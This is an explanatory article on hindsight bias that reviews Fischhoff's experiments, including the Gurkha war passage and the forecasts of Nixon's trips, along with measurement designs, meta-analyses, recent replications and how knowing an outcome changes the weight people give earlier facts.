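# Hindsight bias and its effect on how people weight past events when they update their beliefs

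## What hindsight bias is and how it is measured

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more predictable, or to remember having expected it more, after learning that it happened. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, illustrate it with a voter who thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had about a 60% chance of becoming US president. After Obama won in November, the voter decided that the chance in August must have been at least 80%. The voter had gained outcome knowledge, which means knowing how an uncertain situation turned out, and could not return to their earlier uncertainty.

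The voter's 60% is a foresight judgement, a probability or estimate given without knowing the outcome. Subtracting it from the hindsight judgement of 80% gives a hindsight shift of 20 percentage points. The shift counts as positive when it moves towards the known outcome. If Obama had lost and the voter remembered having said 40%, the shift would also be a positive 20 points, because 40% is closer than 60% to predicting a defeat.

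According to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's definition in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), hindsight bias arises when people do not realise how much observing an event has changed their view of the world.

*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) lists "outcome bias" and "the curse of knowledge" among the other names for hindsight bias, but it helps to distinguish the three. Outcome bias is rating a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, which people can do even if they accept that nobody could have foreseen the result. The curse of knowledge is the wider difficulty that informed people have in imagining what less informed people think. Hindsight bias is roughly the case where the less informed person is one's earlier self.

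### Where the idea came from

Historians complained about the effect before anyone measured it. Roberta Wohlstetter, in her 1962 book on the attack on Pearl Harbor, observed that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", whereas beforehand it is obscure and open to conflicting readings. Georges Florovsky thought that looking back pushes historians towards determinism, because events seen in retrospect fall into a regular pattern and seem inevitable. Fischhoff quotes both in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper.

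In a 1973 essay called "Why I do not attend case conferences", the psychologist Paul Meehl complained that clinicians had an exaggerated feeling of having known all along how a case would end. The remark led to experiments on hindsight bias. According to Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*, Fischhoff came across the essay as a graduate student, in a seminar at the Hebrew University. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky were then just beginning their research in Israel on judgement under uncertainty. Fischhoff wondered whether Meehl had described a quirk of clinicians or a general feature of human judgement, and he made the question his doctoral work.

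Fischhoff used the term "creeping determinism" for the suspected tendency to see reported outcomes as having been relatively inevitable. The name distinguishes it from philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen. Creeping determinism does not require that belief and may affect people who have never thought about the matter.

Fischhoff was not satisfied with the existing evidence for hindsight bias. Much of it was anecdotal, and the rest was hard to interpret because motive and emotion could also affect people's judgments. For example, someone who blames the naval commander at Pearl Harbor may simply want a culprit. People also learn from events, so a person who thinks differently afterward may just be better informed. In his introduction to the papers on *Hindsight bias* in his book *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff describes his own contribution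 as devising tasks that show the bias clearly, as distinct from this genuine learning.

### Three components

Psychologists now divide "I knew it all along" into three components. A person may misremember an earlier judgement, believe that the event had to happen, or believe that they personally could see it coming. The table pairs each component with a question from *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021). Participants answered these questions just after learning how an everyday situation ended.

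| Component | The thought behind it | What people rate or recall, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory distortion | "I said it would happen" | How well they had assumed the situation would turn out |
| Inevitability | "It had to happen" | Whether the circumstances essentially determined the outcome |
| Foreseeability | "I knew it would happen" | Whether they knew how the situation would turn out |

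Memory distortion concerns what the person said, which may be on record. Inevitability concerns the state of the world before the event, and foreseeability concerns the person's own grasp of it. Because the components concern different things, a person can consistently affirm one and deny another. Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, mentions Carl Bowles, a convict who escaped while on an overnight pass from the Oregon State Penitentiary. A determinist could insist that Bowles was bound to escape and still deny that anyone could have foreseen it.

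Blank and Nestler (2006), in *Perceiving events as both inevitable and unforeseeable in hindsight*, surveyed 101 people online about the German city of Leipzig's failed bid to host the Olympic Games. Those who had backed the bid and took its failure badly tended to see the failure as both inevitable and unforeseeable. A questionnaire that added the two answers together could have shown no effect. *How many hindsight biases are there?* (Blank, Nestler and colleagues, 2008) reported election studies in which foreseeability and memory distortion were essentially uncorrelated and sometimes moved in opposite directions.

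Groß and Bayen found that measures of hindsight bias can move in opposite directions within a single group. Their 91 participants, some under 31 and some over 60, listened to 16 everyday scenarios without endings and rated what they expected. They then heard the same scenarios with a good or bad ending. Their recalled expectations shifted 7.2 points towards the ending, but their ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points and their ratings of inevitability by 8.5. A researcher who had asked only about foreseeability would therefore have reported the reverse of hindsight bias, even though the participants' memories showed the bias. Groß and Bayen suspect that inevitability fell because the scenarios gave no reason for their endings, and people are less likely to feel that an outcome had to happen when they can't explain it.

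How the components fit together is less settled. Roese and Vohs arrange them in levels, with memory distortion at the bottom, inevitability in the middle and foreseeability at the top, each level incorporating the one below. They concede that the evidence for this arrangement is sparse. It also can't be quite right if taken literally, because someone who first reads about a battle together with its result has no earlier estimate to misremember, yet may still think the result was inevitable. Blank and his co-authors treat the components as separable and only partly dependent on one another, a view that needs less evidence to support it.

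### The memory design

Researchers mainly use two kinds of experiment to measure hindsight bias. In the memory design, participants estimate an answer, learn the correct one, and then try to recall their original estimate. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, a participant guesses that a standard piano has 50 keys and later learns that it has 88. When asked to recall her first guess, she says 80. The hindsight shift is 80 − 50 = 30 keys, out of the 38-key difference between her guess and the correct answer.

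A single recalled guess that is closer to the truth than the original is weak evidence of hindsight bias, because people misremember their guesses for many reasons. Experimenters therefore include control questions, whose answers participants aren't told before they recall their guesses. People recall their guesses to these questions more accurately, and their errors are random, sometimes towards the truth and sometimes away from it. Hindsight bias is the additional shift towards the truth on questions whose answers participants have learned. Researchers can count how often recalled guesses shift in that direction or measure how far they shift.

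The same procedure works for events. Li, Guo and Hwang (2025), in *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes*, tried it on 84 players from two Korean university teams. An hour before the teams played each other, every player picked his own side to win and rated his confidence. Four days after the match, he tried to recall that rating. Among those who had played, the winners' average confidence was 70.3% before the match and 71.6% as recalled, while the losers' was 68.3% before and 65.0% as recalled. Both are small positive hindsight shifts, because the recalled ratings moved toward the actual result. Forgetting alone gives no reason to expect the winners' ratings to rise and the losers' to fall.

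The great strength of the memory design is that the experimenter knows what the person originally said, so can identify a wrong recollection without judging how likely the event really was. But the design detects bias only in people who forget their estimates. A participant who remembers saying 50 shows no shift, however obvious the answer of 88 now seems to her. An average shift also doesn't show how the error came about. Learning the answer may have made the old estimate harder to retrieve, or it may have influenced the guess people make when retrieval fails, and Groß and Bayen state that their procedure could not separate the two. The design also requires a recorded forecast, which doesn't exist for most events that people later argue about.

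### The hypothetical design

The hypothetical design measures hindsight bias without an earlier forecast. The experimenter randomly divides people into two groups and gives both the same information, but tells only one group the outcome. That group is asked to answer as it would have without knowing the outcome. Roese and Vohs describe a version in which everyone watches a football game, but only some see the ending, in which the home team wins. Suppose those who missed the ending put the home team's chances at 45% on average, and those who saw it say they would have put them at 60%. The hindsight shift is then 15 percentage points.

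In a variant, participants estimate how people who do not know the outcome would answer. This more closely resembles judging another person's decision after the fact, and experimenters can compare the estimates with uninformed people's actual answers.

Because the design requires no forecasts, it suits wars, accidents and old medical cases. Researchers can also vary the outcome more easily than in the memory design. Fischhoff gave participants a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings, so most groups received a false one. If each group considers the ending it was told the likely one, the passage cannot be the reason, because every group read the same facts.

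The hypothetical design cannot show that a particular person is biased. A viewer who saw the home team win and says "I would have said 60%" may be right about herself, since some of the people who missed the ending presumably said 60% too. Only a difference between the group averages reveals bias, and only if the groups were alike to begin with. The design also measures how badly people imagine not knowing something, which is a different failure from forgetting an earlier answer, because they never gave one. Roese and Vohs note that either design can measure inevitability, as long as the question is about the world and not about the person.

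### Learning from an outcome and misreporting the past

Fischhoff's innocent explanation, that people simply learn from what happens, needs a standard for how much an outcome ought to change someone's mind. Bayes' rule, the basic law of probability for revising beliefs, provides one. It is easiest to use in the form of odds, where a probability of 75% becomes odds of 3 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

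The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In the football example, a fan thinks before the game that the home team is as likely as not to be the stronger side, so her prior odds are 1 to 1. She thinks a stronger home team would win such a game 60% of the time and a weaker one 30% of the time, so her forecast of a home win is the average of the two, 45%. The home team wins. That result was twice as likely if the home team is the stronger side, so the likelihood ratio is 60/30 = 2 and the posterior odds are 2 to 1. She should now be about 67% confident that the home team is stronger. If the same teams meet again under the same conditions, her forecast of a home win should be two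 thirds of 60% plus one third of 30%, or 50%.

When she raises her estimate from 45% to 50% for the next game, she is learning, which is reasonable. But her estimate before the first game was still 45%. If someone asks what it was and she says 50%, she is showing hindsight bias, because she is reporting her new belief as the one she held before the game.

Roese and Vohs make the same distinction with a medical example. An X-ray reveals a tumour that was not visible to the unaided eye in an earlier X-ray. The doctor now treating the patient should use the later X-ray, but it is unreasonable to expect the first doctor to have known what could only be learned from it.

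Fischhoff recognized that people can have good reason to raise an outcome's probability after learning that it happened. He imagined a judge who knows of four indistinguishable wars of the British–Gurka kind, two of which the Gurkas won, and then hears of another Gurka victory. The judge may properly raise the probability of a Gurka victory above 50%. Fischhoff's first experiment asked readers who had been told the ending how probable each ending was given the passage, but didn't tell them to set the reported ending aside. He therefore allowed that some of the rise he found might be learning of this sort. His second experiment addressed this problem by instructing people to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Even someone who has learned a great deal from the outcome can follow that instruction correctly by giving the probability they would have given before.

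The hindsight shift is measured by comparing one judgement with another, so the original estimate need not have been accurate. For a one-off event, there is usually no way to establish the correct probability. Fischhoff's example is nuclear war in the 1960s. If someone claims that the chance was 7%, or 98.6%, nobody can prove them wrong. Only 100% can be ruled out, because no such war happened. The voter's 80% may even be a better estimate of Obama's prospects in August 2008 than the original 60%, but it is still false as a report of what the voter believed. Bias is harder to establish in judgements of inevitability and foreseeability, because an outcome can teach people that the signs were better than they had realised. Someone who did not see the outcome coming might therefore be right to say "I could have seen it coming."

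## The experiments that established the effect, and how well they replicate

### Four stories with interchangeable endings

Fischhoff ran his experiments on students at two Israeli universities. They read passages of about 150 words, each about an event with four possible endings. Two passages described historical events, the war between the British and the Gurkhas and a near-riot in Atlanta, Georgia, in July 1967. The other two were case histories of psychotherapy patients, Mrs Dewar and George. Fischhoff chose obscure events so that readers would not know the real ending and would accept a false one.

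Fischhoff randomly divided the readers of each passage into five groups. One group read the passage alone. The other four also read a sentence stating one of the four endings as fact, with a different ending for each group. Everyone then divided 100% among the four endings according to how probable each had been, given the passage. Fischhoff gave two of the passages to two separate sets of students, which made six sub-experiments and 24 comparisons between readers who were told a particular ending and readers who were told none.

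In all 24 comparisons, the readers who had heard the ending rated it more probable. The differences ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8, and 22 of the 24 were statistically significant on their own. Slightly over 70% of the readers who had heard an ending gave it a higher probability than the average reader who had not. To save space, Fischhoff printed the figures for only 16 of the comparisons. Those 16 average 13.5 points, so the eight he left out must have been weaker on average.

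The largest rise came from the Gurkha passage, in a set of 100 English-speaking students with 20 in each group.

| Ending | Average estimate, no ending heard | Average estimate, this ending heard | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 | 2.3 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 | 1.9 |
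| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 | 2.6 |

The last column puts the shift in the terms of Bayes' rule. A probability of 33.8% is odds of 33.8 to 66.2, or about 0.51 to 1. A probability of 57.2% is odds of about 1.34 to 1. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 2.6. Readers who heard of a British victory therefore moved as far as if they had received a piece of evidence 2.6 times more probable when the British are going to win than when they are not. Fischhoff worked out the same ratio for all 24 comparisons. It ran from 1.2 to 3.5 and averaged 1.96, so hearing an ending roughly doubled its odds. (That is less than doubling its probability. An ending that starts at 25% has odds of 1 to 3, and twice those odds is 2 to 3, or 40%.)

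The ratio tended to be higher for endings that uninformed readers thought unlikely. Fischhoff concluded that reports of unlikely endings have more impact. That may be true, but some of the pattern comes from how the ratio is calculated. If the uninformed group's average for an ending is too low by chance, the ending seems less likely than it should and its ratio is too high.

"Creeping determinism" is a fair name for an effect of this size. Only 2.1% of the readers who had been told an ending gave it a probability of 100%, though none of the uninformed readers gave any ending 100%. Most people who believed the Gurkhas had won still thought the British might have won.

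### Asking people to set the ending aside

To rule out the possibility that people had reasonably learned from the ending, Fischhoff next had 80 students read all four passages, each with an ending, and answer as if they did not know what had happened. They still rated the reported ending as more likely than the uninformed groups had in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average. In a further experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the endings, had answered. Those who had been told an ending guessed higher for it in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. Neither average was reliably smaller than the original 10.8, so the instruction to ignore the ending had removed little of its influence, if any.

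The experiment with the 80 students had no uninformed group of its own. Fischhoff reused foresight judgements from his earlier experiment, some of which came from students at a different university, so the comparison is not properly randomised. He did assign the endings at random, though, so the informed groups can serve as controls for one another. Students told that George's therapy had ended in the third of the four possible ways said they would have given that ending a probability of 57.3%, while students told one of the other endings said they would have given it between 32.4% and 38.4%. The students who guessed other people's answers did have their own uninformed group, drawn from the same class.

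The rise varied a good deal between events. This table gives the mean rise for each event in percentage points, calculated from Fischhoff's published group averages.

| Event | Readers gave their own estimate | Readers tried to ignore the ending | Readers guessed other students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurkha war | 17.7 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| Atlanta near-riot | 15.3 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Mrs Dewar | 11.6 | 13.2 | 3.7 |
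| George | 9.4 | 13.9 | 14.5 |

In the Gurkha war passage, which later writers retell most often, the effect almost disappeared when readers tried to ignore the ending they had been told. Those told of a British victory gave it an average probability of 29.8%, against 29.4% among uninformed readers, and for two of the other endings the estimate was lower than that of uninformed readers. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error. The last column supports him, because the effect returned there for the Gurkha passage and shrank for the Mrs Dewar passage. With only 15 to 22 readers in most groups, chance can easily move the result for a single event by several points. The evidence for the effect is therefore the overall direction of the comparisons, and a replication that uses only one passage could miss it by chance.

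Fischhoff also noticed that people's guesses about others closely matched their answers for themselves. Among uninformed students, the two sets of averages differed by only 3.5 points. He inferred that people work out what someone else would have thought by asking what they would have thought themselves, so when they misjudge their own ignorance, they misjudge other people's too.

### Forecasts of Nixon's trips

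Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested whether people also misreport forecasts they had actually made, using Richard Nixon's visits to China in February 1972 and to the Soviet Union that May. Israeli students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to a joint space programme.

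Between two weeks and several months after a trip, Fischhoff and Beyth unexpectedly asked the students to fill in the same questionnaire again, giving the same probabilities as before and reconstructing any they had forgotten. The students then said which outcomes they believed had occurred. Fischhoff and Beyth sorted the answers by those beliefs because the students often disagreed with each other and with the newspapers about what had happened.

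For events that they thought had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. For events that they thought had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower ones, which is too close to half to rule out chance. Only the first result is well supported, though summaries of the study often present the two as symmetrical. One class of students, who forecast both trips, tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had for events that never took place.

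Fischhoff and Beyth offered several explanations for the difference. The probability estimates for many of the outcomes that did not occur had started near zero, which left them little room to fall. People may also notice a report that something happened more than the absence of a report. And when the students made their forecasts, Nixon might still have cancelled the trips, which would have ruled out every listed outcome. That doubt was easy to forget once the trips had taken place.

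According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers, a student who had originally given an event a 50% chance typically remembered giving it about 73% if they thought it had happened and about 39% if not. For all events together, the remembered figure was about 53%, so ordinary forgetting did not change it much. When at least three months separated forecast and recall, 84% of students remembered too high a probability for events they thought had happened, compared with 67% when the gap was two weeks, but this difference falls just short of the usual standard of significance.

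These distortions made the past look less surprising than it had been. The students reported that about 10% of the events they had called impossible had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. When Fischhoff and Beyth repeated the count using the probabilities the students remembered giving, hardly any events with a probability below 30% had happened.

The study has weaknesses. Only 53% of the forecasters were in class for the second questionnaire, and Fischhoff and Beyth had to post it to others. Because the students judged what had happened just after recalling their forecasts, remembering a high probability could sometimes have persuaded them that an obscure event had occurred, rather than the belief raising the probability they remembered. This is hard to believe for the meeting with Mao but more plausible for minor diplomatic agreements. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked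 64 students who had never made a forecast what they would have predicted. Their answers showed a bias in the same direction and of about the same size, so writing down a forecast seems to have given people little protection.

### Facts and laboratory results

Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, tested whether people also feel that they knew facts all along. He used general knowledge questions because, unlike questions about history and diplomacy, they leave no room for argument about what was really probable. His 120 volunteers chose between two answers to each of 75 questions, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and stated how confident they were. Soon afterwards they received 25 questions in one of three forms. One group saw questions it had already answered, with the correct answers circled, and tried to recall its own responses.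 A control group did the same without seeing the correct answers. The remaining volunteers saw 25 new questions with the answers circled and responded as they would have without seeing the answers.

This last group, in the hypothetical design, clearly overestimated how well it would have done unaided. On 19 of the 25 questions, its average probability for the correct answer was higher than that of people who had really answered unaided. In the memory design the effect was slight, with the average probability for the correct answer rising from 61.9% as originally given to 64.5% as recalled. The volunteers had first answered no more than about an hour earlier, and they remembered well. Even the control group recalled 91% of its choices. The bias appeared mostly in the choices people misremembered. Those who had seen the correct answers misremembered 79 choices, and in 52 of these they turned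 a wrong answer into a right one. The control group did so in 40 of its 86 misremembered choices, about what chance would produce. The two designs can therefore give quite different results with identical questions.

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, tested for the effect with scientific findings. In their first experiment, participants read descriptions of studies, one of which tested whether a female rat would behave maternally after an injection of blood from a mother rat. Some participants also learned the supposed result. According to Groß and Bayen, these participants thought the result more probable than uninformed participants did, and more likely to be replicated. Fischhoff's readers were judging something already settled, whereas a replication is in the future. A reported result can evidently make people more confident about the next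 trial as well as the last one.

### The average size of the effect

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, did a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. They pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and giving a higher estimate. They called this small and thought the bias might be less worrying than the literature assumed. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 252 effects from 95 studies. They used a different measure, d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Their average d was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42.

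The two results are closer than they look, because with groups of equal size a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35. Researchers describe them differently, however. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, cite Guilbault's 0.39 in support of calling the effect "large and pervasive". If answers follow a bell curve and d is 0.39, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who does not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

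Whether hindsight bias changes a decision depends on how close the person already is to deciding differently. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias might change nobody's decision in some situations, and at most 7% to 27% of people's decisions in others, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome people learned about. A shift of 10 points would change a juror's decision only if the juror was already just below the threshold.

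The 0.39 may be a little high. Guilbault and colleagues calculated it without the effects whose size they could not determine, and researchers are more likely to leave out the numbers when a result is disappointing. Only 12 of the 95 studies were unpublished. The average also includes studies in which experimenters tried to reduce the bias, which could have lowered it, but Guilbault and colleagues found that these attempts did not reduce the effect, while attempts to increase it worked. Fischhoff had already tried warning people about the bias and urging them to think harder about his almanac questions, without appreciable effect.

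Later meta-analyses have been narrower. Groß and Bayen cite one by Groß and Pachur that compared age groups on numerical questions. Older adults remembered their original answers less well than young adults did, and the correct answer influenced them more when they had to reconstruct their own.

### Why almanac questions give larger effects than events

Both general meta-analyses found unusually large effects with almanac questions, probably in part because the answers to these questions are fixed facts. Absinthe was always a liqueur, and the only uncertainty was in the mind of the person answering. A war could have gone either way, so a reader who learns that the British won can consistently maintain that the Gurkhas had the better chance. People also have opinions about wars and elections, and if the result contradicts those opinions, they may be surprised and remember being surprised.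 Few people feel strongly enough about facts like what absinthe is for that to happen.

Events can also be good or bad for someone, which gives people reasons to claim or deny that they saw them coming. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for positive or negative ones, and answers to almanac questions are almost completely neutral.

The rest may come from how the effect is measured. Because d is the shift divided by the spread of people's answers, a narrower spread makes the effect look larger. Researchers usually ask many almanac questions and can average each person's answers, which narrows the spread. Suppose that outcome knowledge adds 10 points in both kinds of study. If answers about a single war have a standard deviation of 25 points, d is 0.4. If each person's average over 25 almanac questions has a standard deviation of 12 points, d is 0.83. The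 effect would look about twice as large in the almanac study, even though the people in it were no more biased.

The figures for events are therefore the better guide to how people judge wars, accidents or court cases, and they are lower than the overall average.

### Replications that disagree

Two teams have recently tried to repeat Fischhoff's experiment in which readers answer as if they did not know the ending. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, followed the original closely with 890 participants and found an average d of 0.60. They also repeated the first experiment of Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 participants and found an average d of 0.40. In Brazil, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, tested 431 people and found no significant difference between hindsight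 and foresight judgements. When they combined all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, d was 0.12.

A replication atlas on the website of FORRT, a network for open and reproducible research, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, one scored as a success and two as failures. The additional failure is *Replication and extension of Fischhoff (1975)* (Pinto, 2024).

| Replication | Experiment repeated | Participants | Result |
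|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Fischhoff, readers ignore the ending | 890 | d = 0.60 |
| Chen and colleagues | Slovic and Fischhoff, scientific findings | 608 | d = 0.40 |
| Seda and colleagues | Fischhoff, readers ignore the ending | 431, Brazil | Not significant; d = 0.12 when combined |
| Pinto | Fischhoff | Probably the same Brazilian sample | Not significant |

The count of two successful replications to one failure is probably misleading, because the two successes most likely report the same data, first in 2024 and again in 2025. Pinto and Seda's team each extended Fischhoff's experiment to symptoms of depression, and they report the main result in almost the same sentence. Counting that data once leaves one success and one failure, and the success had about twice as many participants.

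The Brazilian estimate is also uncertain because one of the reported numbers may be a misprint. Seda and colleagues give a d of 0.12 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. Such an interval is normally almost symmetric around the estimate, but the midpoint of this one is 0.22. If the interval is right, the effect in Brazil was positive but clearly smaller than the 0.60 that Chen's team found. The upper end of the interval just reaches the bottom of Guilbault's range for the literature as a whole.

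Sample size could partly explain why the separate Brazilian tests found nothing. If the 431 people were divided evenly into one uninformed and four informed groups, each group had about 86 members. A comparison between two groups of that size would miss a true effect of 0.39 more than a quarter of the time, but would almost never miss one of 0.60. So chance alone is a poor explanation if the effect was as strong in Brazil as in Chen's sample.

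The method of combining the results might account for a little more. Uninformed readers in Fischhoff's experiments gave some endings an average probability of 6% and others 44%. If an analyst pools the raw estimates for all the endings, those differences increase the spread and so lower d. With a typical standard deviation of 20 points for a single ending, d would fall by roughly a tenth, far less than the drop from 0.60 to 0.12.

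The remaining differences that could explain the results are in the readers and how they interpreted the passages. Fischhoff's participants were Israeli students in the 1970s, while the Brazilian participants read about a colonial war and an American riot decades later and in a different language. The effect requires people to believe the ending and connect it with the passage, and someone who skims or suspects a trick will do neither. It would help to know how many readers in each sample remembered and believed the ending they had read. Seda and colleagues found no link between hindsight bias and the demographic characteristics they measured, which is weak evidence against an explanation based on who took part.

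Fischhoff's original figures fall between those of the two replications, closer to the larger. In his first experiment, 70% of informed readers exceeded the uninformed average, which implies a d of about 0.5 if the responses follow a bell curve. His results for single events also ranged from almost nothing to more than 17 points. The Brazilian failure to replicate the effect casts doubt on whether short neutral vignettes produce it in every population. It is much weaker evidence against hindsight bias in general, which is also supported by studies of real forecasts, almanac questions and the many settings that Fischhoff lists in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*.

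Some specialists have nevertheless become more cautious about how general the bias is. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study in which Blank, Kieslich and colleagues questioned 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their studies, which means recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the results. Preregistration had practically no correlation with how expected the researchers said their results were (r = −0.01), even though a written prediction ought to make it harder to believe that one expected the results all along. Blank and his colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

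Their result does not show that the researchers were unbiased. Nobody had measured the researchers' expectations beforehand, and people who preregister may differ from those who don't, for instance by testing safer hypotheses. The result also agrees with Fischhoff and Beyth's 1972 finding that students who had written down their forecasts were about as biased as students who had not.

### When the components move in different directions

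An average over many studies also combines answers to different questions. Fischhoff's first readers judged how probable an ending had been, which is close to judging its inevitability, while the students who forecast the outcomes of Nixon's trips later recalled their own forecasts. In Groß and Bayen's study of everyday scenarios, recalled expectations shifted towards the endings but the other two components of hindsight bias reversed, so a pooled figure would not have described any of the three.

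The study's main purpose was to compare 46 adults aged 18 to 30 with 45 aged 64 to 90, and the results again differed by component. The older group's recalled expectations moved further towards the endings than the younger group's did, but the two groups did not differ on foreseeability or inevitability. Age matters where the task depends on memory, and people rating foreseeability or inevitability give a fresh opinion and need not retrieve an old one. Among the older participants, those who could recall fewer of the scenarios showed a larger memory shift.

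Foreseeability and inevitability both fell further after bad endings than after good ones. This may be self-protection, because people who did not see trouble coming have less to blame themselves for. It may also be because the participants were optimistic. Before hearing the endings, their average expectation was 69 on a scale from 0 (bad) to 100 (good), so bad endings were more surprising.

That optimism complicates another finding. In the older group, the memory shift was about 13 points larger after bad endings than after good ones, while the younger group showed no reliable difference. The older participants had started with higher expectations, averaging 76 against the younger group's 63. Anyone who half forgets a rating of 76 is likely to guess closer to the middle of the scale, and that drop counts as hindsight bias if the ending was bad and as its opposite if the ending was good.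 Simple forgetting could therefore produce much of the difference between bad and good endings. It cannot easily explain the overall memory shift, because half the endings were good and half were bad, so the two errors should roughly cancel. Groß and Bayen recommend that future studies include scenarios without endings, which would show whether forgetting produces the difference.

Falling foreseeability also appears outside their scenarios. Groß and Bayen cite a study by Mark and Mellor in which manufacturing workers who had lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than either workers who had kept their jobs or other members of the community. They also cite experiments by Nestler and colleagues in which people who had lost money on a risky share purchase in a fictitious scenario rated the loss as less foreseeable than people did beforehand.

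Depression seems to alter this pattern. *Hindsight bias in depression* reports that participants with more depressive symptoms judged bad endings, but not good ones, to have been more foreseeable and more inevitable. They also remembered their expectations before bad endings as gloomier than they had been, so all three components of hindsight bias shifted in the same direction. Seda and colleagues found no such link in Brazil, but they used Fischhoff's neutral passages, in which nothing happens to the reader, and found hardly any hindsight bias that depression could have influenced.

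Explanations matter too, as Nestler and colleagues found. Groß and Bayen's scenarios offered none, whereas readers of Fischhoff's Gurkha passage could find a reason for whichever ending they heard. The Gurkhas were brave and fought on ground that suited them, but there were only some 12,000 of them, and the British officers learned caution after their early defeats. Fischhoff found that readers' ratings of which facts had mattered changed with the ending.

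## How knowing the outcome changes the weight given to earlier facts

After estimating how probable each ending had been, Fischhoff's readers saw the passage split into separate facts. They rated how relevant or important each fact had been in determining the outcome, on a scale from one to seven. The table gives the average ratings for four of the 12 facts in the Gurkha passage, from 80 Hebrew-speaking students, about 16 in each group.

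| Fact in the passage | No ending heard | British victory heard | Gurkha victory heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
| The campaign began in November 1814 and was not glorious | 4.50 | 4.61 | 5.89 |
| The Gurkhas were only some 12,000 strong | 6.00 | 4.44 | 5.11 |
| The Gurkhas were brave and fought on ground that suited them | 5.50 | 4.61 | 4.11 |

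Some of these changes are easy to understand, because officers learning caution after early defeats would help explain a later victory, while an inglorious campaign would help explain a defeat. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

Other ratings changed in the opposite direction from what the reported outcome would suggest. Readers told of a British victory rated the Gurkhas' small numbers much lower than uninformed readers did, although that fact should help explain the victory. Readers told of a Gurkha victory also gave the Gurkhas' bravery a lower rating. Fischhoff claimed only that some of the differences were readily interpretable, and later writers nearly always repeat the example of the officers. Individual averages are unreliable because each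 group had so few readers. The scale also didn't record which side a fact favoured, so a high rating could mean that the fact had helped the winner or that the winner had overcome it.

Across all 12 facts, the average rating was 4.99 with no ending, 4.87 after a British victory and 4.50 after a Gurkha victory. Hearing an ending therefore did not make the facts seem more important overall, but it did change which ones seemed important.

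Fischhoff tested for this with an analysis of variance. He was looking for an interaction, which means that the differences between the facts' ratings depend on the ending. The method separates an interaction from other possible effects, such as readers of one ending rating every fact higher than readers of another, or some facts seeming important whatever the ending. Readers who heard of a British victory rated the officers' lesson 1.17 points above the inglorious campaign, while readers who heard of a Gurkha victory rated it 1.78 points below. Without an interaction, the gap would be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Fischhoff found a significant interaction in all six sub-experiments.

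When he told students to answer as if they had not heard the ending, their ratings still depended on it. Students who tried to ignore a British victory believed they would have seen the importance of the officers' lesson anyway. Those who guessed how other students had answered thought the others had seen it too.

Fischhoff also compared readers who knew the ending and tried to ignore it with readers who knew it but did not try to ignore it. Both groups differed from uninformed readers in the same direction on 128 of 184 ratings, compared with about 92 expected by chance. That count probably overstates the support for his case, because both groups were compared with the same uninformed readers. If the uninformed readers happened to rate a fact unusually high, both of the other groups would seem to have lowered their ratings of it. The interaction is better evidence, since it depends on differences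 between people who heard different endings.

### From a known ending to a sense of inevitability

Fischhoff's explanation is that people assimilate an outcome, immediately combining it with everything else they know about the event. A reader who learns that the British won tries to make sense of the passage and its ending together. She reinterprets the facts and gives some of them more weight than before. When she then judges how likely the victory was, the situation seems like one that would lead to a British victory, and she finds it hard to imagine the war going differently. Because making sense of the ending takes so little effort, she doesn't notice that it has changed her view.

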